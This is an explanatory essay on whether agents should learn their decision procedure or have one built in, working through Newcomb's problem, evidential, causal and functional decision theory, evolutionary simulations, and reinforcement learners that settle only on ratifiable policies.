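# Should agents learn how to decide or have a decision rule built in?

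## The question, and the problem that makes it hard

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Its decision procedure is whatever turns its information and goals into a choice. The agent can learn this procedure by trying things and keeping what works, or somebody can work out a rule beforehand for it to apply to each situation. Both methods usually lead to the same choices, so it hardly matters which is used. The best-known case where they can lead to different ones is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes that philosophers have argued over since 1969.

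### Two ways to justify a rule

On the learning view, the agent's own record of results justifies a choice rule. In the simplest version, called the law of effect, an agent should repeat whatever was followed by high reward in similar situations. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, gives a reason why someone might want to choose this way. Decision theories disagree about counterfactuals, or what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, and nobody can test a counterfactual. A person who left a box on the table never observes what would have happened if she had taken it. But an agent can act on the record of what did happen without settling which theory is right.

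People who want to specify the rule in advance rely on argument instead. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats the rival theories as step-by-step procedures that a programmer could write into a machine. Each procedure takes in beliefs and observations, computes an expected value for each available act, and performs the act with the highest value. The case for one procedure over another then rests on how it handles a range of imagined problems and on whether its way of comparing acts makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* holds that decision theory should cover all possible decision problems, not just realistic ones. No agent has a record on most of those problems, and some choices come only once.

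The two camps are closer than this makes them sound. A rule that multiplies probabilities by utilities needs probabilities, and an agent gets most of those from experience. Yudkowsky and Soares take the agent's beliefs as an input and leave open how it formed them. So someone who favors a built-in rule can accept an agent that learns what the world is like, and wants to fix in advance only how it gets from those beliefs to a choice. An agent that learns how to decide also has to start with something built in.

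### A driver learns her route

A driver can get to work by a bridge or a tunnel. Taking the bridge this Tuesday is an act. Her policy gives the probability of each act in each situation. For example, she might take the bridge nine times in ten on dry days and always take the tunnel in rain. The reward is the number that learning is meant to increase, here the negative of her minutes on the road. An action value is her estimate of the reward that follows a given act in a given situation. Computer scientists who study learning from reward, known as reinforcement learning, call it a Q-value.

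After each trip she revises the estimate for the road she took. A common formula moves it part of the way towards the latest result:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If her estimate for the bridge was −30, today's trip took 40 minutes and α is 0.1, her new estimate is −31. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the fuller version, called Q-learning. It adds a term for the value of the situation that the act leads to, which matters when one choice affects the next. For a single choice of road, she can drop that term.

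She also needs exploration, which means trying acts that do not currently look best in order to learn what they yield. Suppose an accident blocked the tunnel on the one morning she tried it and held her up for 90 minutes. If she always takes the road with the better estimate, she will never try the tunnel again, and her estimate for it will stay at −90. A crude remedy is to follow the better estimate on most mornings and take the other road on a few mornings chosen at random. She can explore less often as her estimates improve. If her policy then stops changing, it has converged.

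Regret is how much less reward she collected than the best policy in some stated class would have over the same period. If the tunnel takes 25 minutes on average and the bridge takes 30, then after forty mornings on the bridge she has 200 minutes of regret against a policy of always taking the tunnel. If the class also includes policies that switch roads with the weather, her regret for those forty mornings may be higher.

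The driver brought much of this with her instead of learning it from her trips. This includes her focus on time rather than fuel or the view, her use of separate estimates for wet and dry days but not for Mondays and Fridays, how fast she revised those estimates, and how often she experimented.

A learner that works with explicit hypotheses starts with even more built in. A Bayesian learner, for example, needs a list of possible environments, a starting probability for each, and a rule for updating those probabilities as evidence comes in. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, note that the strongest guarantees for such learners depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses. They find this assumption implausible outside closed settings. The real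 world contains the learner itself and other systems at least as complicated, and no list of manageable size will include a complete description of that world. If the true environment is missing from the list, a Bayesian learner can become confident in a false one.

Even the reward can depend on a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) studied an agent that tries to get a high score from an overseer who scores each act by the utility she expects from it. The overseer needs a decision theory to calculate that expectation. The agent's behavior then depends on both her theory and the one it uses to maximize its score, and it may not have learned either.

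Nobody really defends a learner with nothing built in, so the disagreement is over how much to build in, and especially whether to include the comparison of acts.

### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb had devised some years earlier. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing, and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. Nothing will now change the contents, and the agent knows all of this.

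| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more in either column. One act dominates another if it does better whatever the circumstances, and avoiding dominated acts seems like common sense. But the forecasts are nearly always right, so nearly everyone who one-boxes ends up in the top left cell and nearly everyone who two-boxes ends up in the bottom right. Nozick presented the puzzle as a clash between dominance and the principle of maximizing expected utility, under which an agent weights the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the largest total.

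Later theorists traced the problem to expected utility, because "the probability of this outcome if I do that" can mean two things, and there is a decision theory for each.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put both into one framework. Let K stand for a way things might be in all the respects that the agent's act cannot influence, such as the opaque box being full. Let u(K, A) be the utility to expect from act A if K holds. Then, with both sums running over every possible K:

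Evidential: V(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) × u(K, A)

Causal: U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × u(K, A)

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that she performs it, so she weights each K by its probability given that she does A. (This probability is undefined if she is certain she will not do A.) Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence, so she weights each K by its plain probability. The two rules differ only in these weights. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew the distinction in print in 1978, thought of V as measuring how welcome the news of the act would be and U as measuring how well the act serves the agent's goals.

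Now the arithmetic. Let utility equal dollars, and let p be the chance that the forecast is correct, the same for both choices. Under EDT:

one-boxing: 1,000,000p

two-boxing: 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher average payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, one-boxing yields $990,000 on average and two-boxing yields $11,000. Even 50.1 per cent accuracy would be enough to favour one-boxing, because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. If the hidden prize were only $10,000, the threshold would rise to 0.55, which a perceptive friend might still reach.

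For CDT the number that matters is the agent's probability that the box is full, whatever that happens to be. Call it q. Since her act has no influence on the contents, q is the same in both sums:

one-boxing: 1,000,000q

two-boxing: 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of q. This difference does not depend on p, so it would be the same even with a perfect predictor.

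Both calculations have strong intuitions behind them. A defender of EDT can say that someone who wants to know how much she would get from an act should look only at the worlds in which she performs it, and in those worlds the probability of a full box is Pr(K | A). One-boxers also go home richer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* takes that as its starting point.

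*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives an argument for the other side. The agent imagines a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and can signal which choice would be better for her. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the friend's advice before any signal arrives, and it is odd to ignore advice she knows to be sound. Schwarz reports more than fifty years of debate with no consensus in sight, and Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT on other grounds, also treat the right answer here as an open question.

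A third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), also recommends one-boxing, but it doesn't treat the act merely as evidence. Under FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The predictor's forecast is one of those places, so she treats the forecast as varying with her choice. At 99 per cent accuracy, she therefore compares the same $990,000 and $11,000.

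Newcomb's problem has the same structure as cases that involve no aliens or brain scans. Suppose two suspects sit in separate cells. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight. One of them is 80 per cent confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice. Under EDT she stays silent, because her expected sentence is 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 years if she confesses. Under CDT she confesses, because confessing shortens her sentence by three years if her partner confesses and by one year if her partner stays silent. The similarity between the suspects plays the role of the prediction in Newcomb's problem, and the reduction in her sentence plays the role of the $1,000.

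### Why ordinary choices hide the disagreement

Cases like these are easy to miss because the theories agree in ordinary life. Schwarz gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing after study at 1, failing after study at −8, passing without study at 5 and failing without it at −2. She thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 per cent chance if she does not. Studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

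That is the EDT calculation, and if the whole difference between 90 and 20 per cent is the effect of studying, it is the CDT calculation too. The student's act influences whether she passes, so CDT also lets the probability of passing change with the act. Nobody is predicting whether she will study, so FDT has nothing else to vary. A student who knew none of these theories, but kept separate averages of how things had gone after studying and after not studying, would see them move towards 0.1 and −0.6 over enough similar exams and would end up studying as well.

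The student might wrongly reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should go out. This is dominance reasoning, and it fails here because passing depends on studying. Each side in the Newcomb debate thinks the other has made a similar mistake. The evidential theorist thinks the two-boxer treats the contents of the box as independent of her choice, even though her choice tells her a great deal about them. The causal theorist replies that the contents are independent in the only way that matters, because the choice cannot affect them, and that the one-boxer mistakes evidence about the contents for influence over them.

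According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the three theories assign every act the same expected utility if everything that correlates with the agent's act, except the agent's own decision procedure, does so because the act causes it. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, points out that EDT and CDT give the same results in normal circumstances, so our intuitions about those circumstances cannot decide between them. I think this also applies to learners.

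The driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel will settle on the quicker route whichever theory is true, so her success is not evidence for any of them. Bell and colleagues note that learners like her do find the best policy in ordinary decision problems, where the outcome depends only on the situation and the act.

This changes when others can predict what the agent will do. Bell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that picks at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful days will presumably have the better record because fewer accidents make up for slower journeys. But if many such cars are on the road, all of them careful, and people find out, drivers start to cut in front of them and deny them right of way, as reporters and researchers have observed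 with real vehicles. Journeys then get much longer, and some of the gain in safety disappears.

The earlier record was accurate about what a careful day earned when nobody expected one, but it had no data on what carefulness earns as a known policy. In a Newcomb-like problem, the outcome depends on both the agent's act and a prediction of its choice or policy. In Newcomb's original version, some learners take one box and others take two. If the predictor forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, each choice has a steady average reward, so the learner faces an ordinary problem. If it forecasts only the policy, the reward for each act shifts as the learner's own habits change.

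## Repeating what has paid off

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem every morning, with new boxes and a new forecast each time. Whichever choice she makes, there is a 90 per cent chance that the predictor forecast it correctly. She has no opinion about causes or counterfactuals. She just keeps a notebook with two running averages, one for the mornings when she took only the opaque box and one for the mornings when she took both. On most mornings she makes whichever choice has the higher average, and now and then she tries the other. This is the law of effect applied to Newcomb's problem. After 1,000 mornings of each choice, her notebook should look roughly like this:

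| Choice | Mornings | Opaque box full | Total winnings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 1,000 | 900 | $900,000,000 | $900,000 |
| Both boxes | 1,000 | 100 | $101,000,000 | $101,000 |

From then on she will one-box almost every time. Every reward in the second row includes the extra $1,000 that makes two-boxing the dominant act. But the opaque box was full far more often on the mornings when she one-boxed, a difference worth $800,000 a morning.

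### Why the averages lead to EDT

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, makes the general claim: an agent who does what high rewards have followed in past problems of a similar structure ends up acting as EDT prescribes. He calls the result trivial to prove, and a few lines are enough. Take all the rounds in which the agent did A and sort them by K, the way things stood in the respects that her act could not influence. Then, as a matter of arithmetic, with the sum running over every K,

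average reward after A = Σ (share of those rounds in which K held) × (average reward when K held)

As the number of rounds grows, the share approaches Pr(K | A) and the average reward approaches u(K, A). The whole sum therefore approaches Σ Pr(K | A) × u(K, A), which is V(A), the quantity an agent maximizes under EDT. The agent with the notebook never calculates this sum. She doesn't need to know what K is, or that there is a predictor.

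Oesterheld gives two reasons for writing down such an easy proof. The first is that people often find this description of EDT surprising, because the theory is reputed to be much stranger. Isaacs and Levinstein recall the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 charge that EDT commends an irrational policy of managing the news, as if the agent were choosing an act for what it would reveal rather than for what it would do. The agent with the notebook makes the same choices just by repeating what has paid off, without trying to manage any news. The second reason is practical. Simple reward learners are common in artificial intelligence, and the result helps to predict what they will do in Newcomb-like problems and to build agents that follow a chosen decision theory.

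She could also use the notebook to reach the opposite choice. If someone tells her that her act has no influence on the contents of the opaque box, she might pool the counts of full boxes for the two choices. The box was full on 1,000 of the 2,000 mornings, so she puts the chance of a full box at one half. Her expected payoff is then $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing. This is the CDT calculation, done with the same data. Unlike the calculation that favors one-boxing, it requires a belief about causes that the averages cannot supply.

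Causal and evidential theorists agree on what payoff to expect, on average, once an agent has acted, as Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. A two-boxer who trusts the predictor has to believe, as she picks up both boxes, that she will probably get only $1,000, but she denies that this expectation is the right guide to choosing.

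### What the record has to be like

The proof assumes that the rounds are similar, that the chances stay the same from round to round, and that the agent tries each act often enough. Each assumption can fail even in a simple case.

Which situations count as similar depends on how the agent sorts her experiences. Suppose that on half the mornings a different predictor sets up the boxes and forecasts by tossing a coin. If the agent cannot tell the two predictors apart, one-boxing averages $700,000 and two-boxing $301,000, so she does well to one-box every time. If she can tell them apart but still keeps a single pair of averages, she will also one-box on the coin-toss mornings and give up $1,000 each time. A defender of EDT would avoid this mistake because she would calculate her probabilities from everything she knew, including which predictor she was facing. So the learner matches EDT only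 as far as her sorting reflects what she knows. She also needs some way of sorting situations before she can start taking averages.

The chances also have to stay the same. If the predictor gets worse over the years, an average over all past mornings reflects the change slowly. An agent who uses a constant learning rate of 0.1 adapts faster, since a result from twenty tries ago has only about an eighth of the influence of the latest one, but her estimates never settle completely.

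Even with such a large difference between the averages, an agent who stops exploring too early can make the same mistake as the driver who gave up on the tunnel after one bad morning. If she tries each act only once, there is a 10 per cent chance that one-boxing gets her an empty box and an average of $0. She will then never one-box again, because two-boxing always pays at least $1,000, and she will earn about $101,000 a round instead of $900,000.

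A predictor's fixed accuracy makes Newcomb's problem an ordinary learning problem only if the agent cannot make random choices that the predictor fails to foresee, as Bell and colleagues note. If she chooses by tossing a coin whose result the predictor cannot foresee, its forecasts will be right only half the time. Her average payoffs will then be about $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, so two-boxing will look slightly better. This problem is more serious for learners that estimate the value of acts while their own policy keeps changing.

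### Selection across generations

A population can go through the same process even if none of its members learns anything. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents always one-box, the rest always two-box, and each has offspring of the same type in proportion to her winnings. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers grows almost ninefold each generation, and the one-boxers' share rises from 1 per cent to 8, 45, 88 and then 98 per cent. Reproduction takes the place of the notebook by spreading the way of choosing that had the higher average reward.

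*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) models the problem as a game in which players from a population of predictors are randomly matched with players from a population of "predictees". The predictors can see which type of predictee they are facing. One type takes her own predictability into account when she calculates expected utility (the "Backtracking Principle"), and so she one-boxes. The other type ignores it (the "Disconnection Principle") and two-boxes. Evolution is indirect because selection acts on how predictees calculate, which then determines what they choose. Given predictability, selection favors the type that follows the Backtracking Principle.

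The result does not require the choice to change the earlier forecast. In the journal version, Albert and Heiner (2003) give an explicit causal analysis to prove that the result needs no unusual causal assumptions. An agent has her type before anyone makes a forecast, and the type influences both the forecast and the choice. The most important assumption is that predictors can see the type. If they could not, backtrackers would find full boxes no more often than anyone else and would earn $1,000 less per round.

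Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated such contests, mainly between FDT and CDT agents. One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which two players earn 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator 1. A third of the population always defected, as CDT agents would in a single round, a third always cooperated, and a third were FDT agents. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90 per cent of the time. The FDT agents assumed that another FDT agent who saw the same signal would make the same choice, so they cooperated when the signal indicated a fellow FDT agent and defected otherwise. Their expected score in the first generation was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators.

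Topper then let populations of 10,000 agents evolve. In each generation, 1 per cent of the agents reproduced, 1 per cent died and 0.1 per cent changed to a random type. High scorers were more likely to reproduce, and low scorers were more likely to die. The FDT agents' success depended on how well players could read each other. When signals were right 60 per cent of the time or less, the FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile, so they defected like the CDT agents and spread at the same rate. At around 65 per cent, the FDT agents eventually took over.

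The FDT agents also took over when CDT agents outnumbered them by about nine to one at the start, and Topper concludes that CDT is vulnerable to invasion. But random changes of type must have accounted for most of their rise, which makes the result less impressive. The FDT agents only began to cooperate with each other when the two types were about equally common. Until then they behaved just like the defectors and had no advantage. With the random changes switched off, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

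Topper left EDT out of the contest because of its problems and its unpopularity. This makes it hard to credit the victory to FDT in particular. An EDT agent who thought a like-minded opponent would probably choose the same way she did would also cooperate, for much the same payoffs.

Topper's other main test does separate them. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing both full. Let H be the large prize, L the small one and p the predictor's accuracy. An agent who finds the second box empty takes L. The average rewards are then:

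one-boxing when both are full: pH + (1 − p)L

two-boxing when both are full: (1 − p)(H + L) + pL

Topper set H at 10,000, L at 1,000 and p at 0.99, which gives one-boxers 9,910 and two-boxers 1,100. FDT agents one-box here and CDT agents two-box. The FDT agents spread so fast that even a population that started with only CDT agents reached the same state within 200 generations, once random changes of type had introduced a few FDT agents.

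One-boxing gives the higher average reward in this version only when H/L is greater than p/(2p − 1). With 70 per cent accuracy, the large prize must be more than 1.75 times the small one, and with 60 per cent accuracy, more than three times. When Topper drew the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly took over in three of the first six runs. They could have lost a run only by chance, because Topper programmed them to one-box only when this gave their type the higher average, so at worst they would do the same as the CDT agents. The simulation shows how quickly selection magnifies a difference in average reward, but the difference itself follows from the two formulas.

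With transparent boxes, the agent with the notebook would instead learn to take both, if she keeps a separate average for each thing she sees. On mornings when both boxes are full, she will find that taking both pays 11,000 and taking one pays 10,000. EDT also recommends taking both, because once she can see the money, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. But the predictor will then seldom fill the second box for her, and her overall average will fall towards 1,100. One-boxers spread under selection because an agent's number of offspring depends on all her rounds, and so on how often the second box is full.

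The link between past success and EDT depends partly on what the learner assigns values to. Bell and colleagues describe Oesterheld's note and Albert and Heiner's model as cases in which the learner assigns values directly to policies, or more generally to whatever the agent chooses. Such a learner settles on the policy with the highest expected utility, in the evidential sense, among those it considers. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the best policy includes an act that looks $1,000 worse than the alternative at the moment of choice, at the standard stakes. Doing what has worked therefore leads to different choices depending on whether the record is of policies or of acts in the situations where the agent took them.

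The results can also depend on how a programmer fills in the details of a theory. In Topper's third game, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The simulated CDT agents knew what share of the population was of each type, but left other CDT agents out of their calculations because Topper saw no clear way for them to predict one another. In the first round, with equal numbers of CDT agents, FDT agents and players who guessed at random, the CDT agents guessed 23.68 and the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly two-thirds of the average. FDT agents eventually settled at about 78 per cent of the population. Topper concedes that this version of CDT is rather shallow. A CDT agent could estimate the other CDT agents' guesses from past rounds, as she would for any other player, so the result is due more to the program than to CDT.

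### Does repetition change the problem?

A defender of CDT can accept all the figures so far and still object that playing Newcomb's problem a thousand times is a different problem from playing it once. In a long series, the choice in one round may affect what the boxes contain in later rounds. One-boxing could then be worthwhile because it increases later winnings, and its success would be no evidence about what to do in a single round, where there are no later winnings to consider.

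The objection works if the predictor goes by the agent's record. Suppose it forecasts that she will do what she did yesterday, and that a clerk misreads the note one time in ten. One-boxing today then costs $1,000 and raises the chance of a full box tomorrow from 10 to 90 per cent, a gain of $800,000 on average. Her act causes this gain in the ordinary sense, so under CDT she will one-box every morning except the last, as long as she cares about tomorrow's money at all. Topper compares this to reputation in game theory, where a player gives up a gain in one round so that others will trust her in later ones.

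The simple notebook can do worse than CDT with this predictor. Suppose the agent chooses at random each morning for a trial period, then settles permanently on the choice with the higher average. During the trial, the box has a one-half chance of being full whichever choice she makes, because its contents depend on what she did the day before. Her averages approach $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. If the trial is long enough to reveal the difference, she settles on two-boxing and then earns about $101,000 a morning. If she kept following her averages, she would soon return to one-boxing because two-boxing would earn so little. But her averages would still be misleading, because one-boxing pays off a day later and she credits the money to whatever she does that day. To credit it correctly, she must treat "I one-boxed yesterday" as a separate situation and use the fuller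 learning formula, Q-learning, which also gives an act credit for the situation it leads to.

Suppose the predictor keeps no records. Each morning it scans the agent's brain, makes a forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time, fills the box or leaves it empty, and deletes the scan. In Topper's terms, others now judge her by access to her decision process in the present round, without needing to know her past. Her choice today does not affect tomorrow's box through any record, so an agent who follows CDT has no reason to invest in later rounds by one-boxing. She takes both boxes on all 1,000 mornings and earns about $101 million, while the agent with the notebook earns nearly $900 million. The choice is repeated as often as before, so repetition alone cannot explain why one-boxing pays.

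The objection can still be rescued in one way, because an agent who learns from experience changes a little with every round. If she one-boxes today and finds a million dollars, she will be more inclined to one-box tomorrow, and tomorrow's scan may detect this. A CDT agent who knows this about herself could one-box today to train herself. This would again be an ordinary investment, with her brain serving as the record of her past choices.

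To remove that possibility, suppose each person plays only once. A thousand strangers have already played, the predictor scanned each of them separately, and the next player can see the results. One-boxers averaged $900,000 and two-boxers averaged $101,000. She has no future rounds to influence and no habit to train. She takes one box if she does what has worked well for others in her position, but both if she follows CDT. This is the same disagreement as in the original problem, even with no causal links between rounds.

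She does need a reason to think that she resembles the people on the board. The predictor might be good at reading people who choose on impulse but hopeless with people who have studied the averages first. In that case the strangers' results are a poor guide for her, and she would want results from people who had also studied the averages. But if the predictor is equally good with people like her, the board is as good a guide to what she can expect to win from each choice as a thousand rounds of her own would have been.

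Repeated cases can show an agent how often the box is full for people who make each choice, and they can rule out that the two-boxers were merely unlucky. They don't settle whether, in a single case, she should weight the possible contents by those separate frequencies, as under EDT, or by one probability that stays the same for both acts, as under CDT. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. A causal theorist can say that most of the two-boxers on the board faced an empty box and did the best they could. The averages cannot refute this, because nobody on the board made both choices with the same forecast.

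## Learning the value of single acts

With a predictor of fixed accuracy, an agent who tracks the average payoff of each choice learns to one-box. She may learn to two-box instead if the predictor knows only how likely she is to one-box. Bell and colleagues studied standard reinforcement learners in cases like this second one. They proved that a learner who keeps a value for each act and never stops exploring can settle only on a policy whose acts all look best while she follows it. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is two-boxing.

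### A predictor that knows only the policy

Bell and colleagues introduced the Newcomblike decision process, a model in which the reward and the next situation can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on the present situation and the act. The model does not require others in the environment to respond rationally to the policy, whereas the other players in a game normally would. For example, the drivers around a self-driving car may react to a crude idea of how it behaves.

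In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which generalizes the model, the environment can respond to a policy simply by running a copy of the agent's program to determine what the agent would do. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs such a copy once each morning and fills the opaque box if the copy one-boxes. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, so does the copy. But each makes its own random draw, so the copy's choice gives no information about how the agent's draw will turn out that day.

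Bell and colleagues' version has the same structure with smaller prizes. The transparent box always holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The average rewards are:

one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 5 + 10p

the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average from the policy |
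|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing in every row, but the learner's policy earns less the more often she two-boxes. An agent following CDT makes the same comparison between acts. The learner has no beliefs about causes, but she reaches the same conclusion because she compares acts under one policy at a time.

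Her next act depends on how she turns her estimates into choices. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the act with the highest estimate but tries something else a small share ε of the time. A softmax learner takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(estimate ÷ temperature). At a high temperature she chooses almost at random, and as the temperature falls she increasingly favors the act with the highest estimate.

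A softmax learner who starts out one-boxing half the time averages 10 from two-boxing and 5 from one-boxing, so she shifts towards two-boxing. The opaque box is then full less often and both averages fall, but the difference between them stays at 5. If her estimates keep up with her policy, she will one-box 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 5 and 0.7 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. As the temperature approaches zero, she ends up always two-boxing and earns 5 a morning, compared with 10 for a committed one-boxer.

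She reads her results correctly, since two-boxing did pay more on the mornings when she tried it. But she can't tell from those averages that becoming a two-boxer emptied the box.

### Why she can settle only on a ratifiable policy

A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes is best, given that the agent follows that policy. Always one-boxing fails this test, because an agent who always one-boxes would get 15 by taking both boxes just once. Always two-boxing passes, because an agent who always two-boxes would get nothing by taking only the opaque box. No mixture of the two passes, because two-boxing is better whatever the probability of each.

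Bell and colleagues' main theorem assumes that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes an act whose estimated value is the highest or very close to it. It also assumes that if her policy converges, her estimates converge to the true average rewards under the limiting policy. It follows that if her policy converges, the limiting policy is ratifiable in every situation she keeps meeting.

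To sketch the proof, suppose her policy converged to one that sometimes takes an act with a lower average than some alternative. Her estimates would eventually reflect the difference and she would stop taking the inferior act, so her policy could not have converged to that one. She must keep exploring for this argument to work, because the better alternative might be an act that her policy never takes.

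The theorem covers most familiar learners of this type. Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning and two common variants meet the second assumption if the agent tries every act infinitely often, her learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to her policy. The same continuity condition guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists. Continuity is a reasonable condition for a predictor that estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling her behavior, since a tiny change in her policy then only slightly changes its forecasts.

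The word "ratifiable" comes from philosophy. Some decision theorists hold that a decision is rational only if the act it selects still looks best once the agent accounts for having made that decision. Decision theorists disagree over whether rationality requires this, and separating the decision from the act usually takes some work. In Bell and colleagues' model, the policy serves as the decision and the act is a random draw from it.

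A ratifiable policy is not always a good one. Suppose an agent and her opponent each choose a or b, drawing their choices from the same policy. Both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a one time in three are all ratifiable. These policies earn 2, 1 and about 0.67 on average, so a learner who settles on one of them may earn only a third of what she could.

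The loss can be much larger. Bell and colleagues give an example with two acts in which the first always yields 1 more than the second, but both lose 100 × (p − ½)², where p is the probability that the agent takes the first act. The agent does best by taking the first act 50.5 per cent of the time, which gives her about 0.5. But since the first act always looks better, the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which gives her −24.

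Bell and colleagues also proved a weaker result for learners who may stop exploring. If such a learner's policy converges, all the acts she still takes with positive probability must have equal averages. This condition does not cover acts she has given up, so a policy that always takes the same act satisfies it automatically, and a learner can keep one-boxing forever. If one-boxing has been paying 10 and a few early tries led her to estimate two-boxing at 6, she has no reason to try two-boxing again. Giving up on an act too early lost the driver time, but here it would double the learner's income. Only luck or her starting estimates, however, would have led her to the right act.

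### Learners that keep changing

The theorem applies only if the learner's policy converges, and it may not. Bell and colleagues show this with another well-known puzzle, Death in Damascus. Death will come for the agent tomorrow, and she can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided to go to the city where he predicts she will be, but he can predict only her policy. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If she goes to Aleppo with probability a, staying in Damascus is worth 10a and going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − a). These are equal only when a is one half, so the even mixture is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

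An ε-greedy learner cannot settle on an even mixture, because she always favors whichever city has the higher estimated value. If she favors Damascus, Death usually goes there and Aleppo starts to look safer. Once she favors Aleppo, the reverse happens, so her policy never converges if she explores forever.

Softmax learners can settle on a mixture. Bell and colleagues tested this in an asymmetric version of the problem, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, going there is worth 5a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 5a, and going to Damascus is worth 10a. These are equal when a is two thirds, so the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three. This is again the best policy, with an average reward of about 6.7.

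In the experiments, the learner's temperature on round n was n to the power −c, so a larger c meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues simulated 20,000 runs per cooling rate, and 510,000 per rate at more closely spaced values of c between 0.5 and 0.55, where the results changed abruptly. They counted a run as a success if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. A learner who always went to Aleppo would average only 5 there. Learners who cooled slowly enough reliably found the right mixture, but those who cooled too quickly could get stuck on one city before their estimates had adjusted.

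Slow cooling does not always help. In Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem, which has three acts, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. A softmax learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it. They proved that her policy almost surely never converges under a technical condition, which softmax learners with falling temperatures satisfy.

Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the same thing happens in a much simpler game. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probabilities as she does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If she mostly plays rock, so does her opponent, and paper starts to look good. She moves to paper, then scissors looks good, and then rock again. They expect that softmax learners never converge here, even if they cool slowly, and that for an ε-greedy learner even the long-run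 share of rounds in which she plays each move never settles. Their evidence is a few simulated runs of each learner and an analysis of the direction in which its behavior tends to move. In five runs with 1 per cent exploration, the ε-greedy learners went round the three moves in longer and longer cycles.

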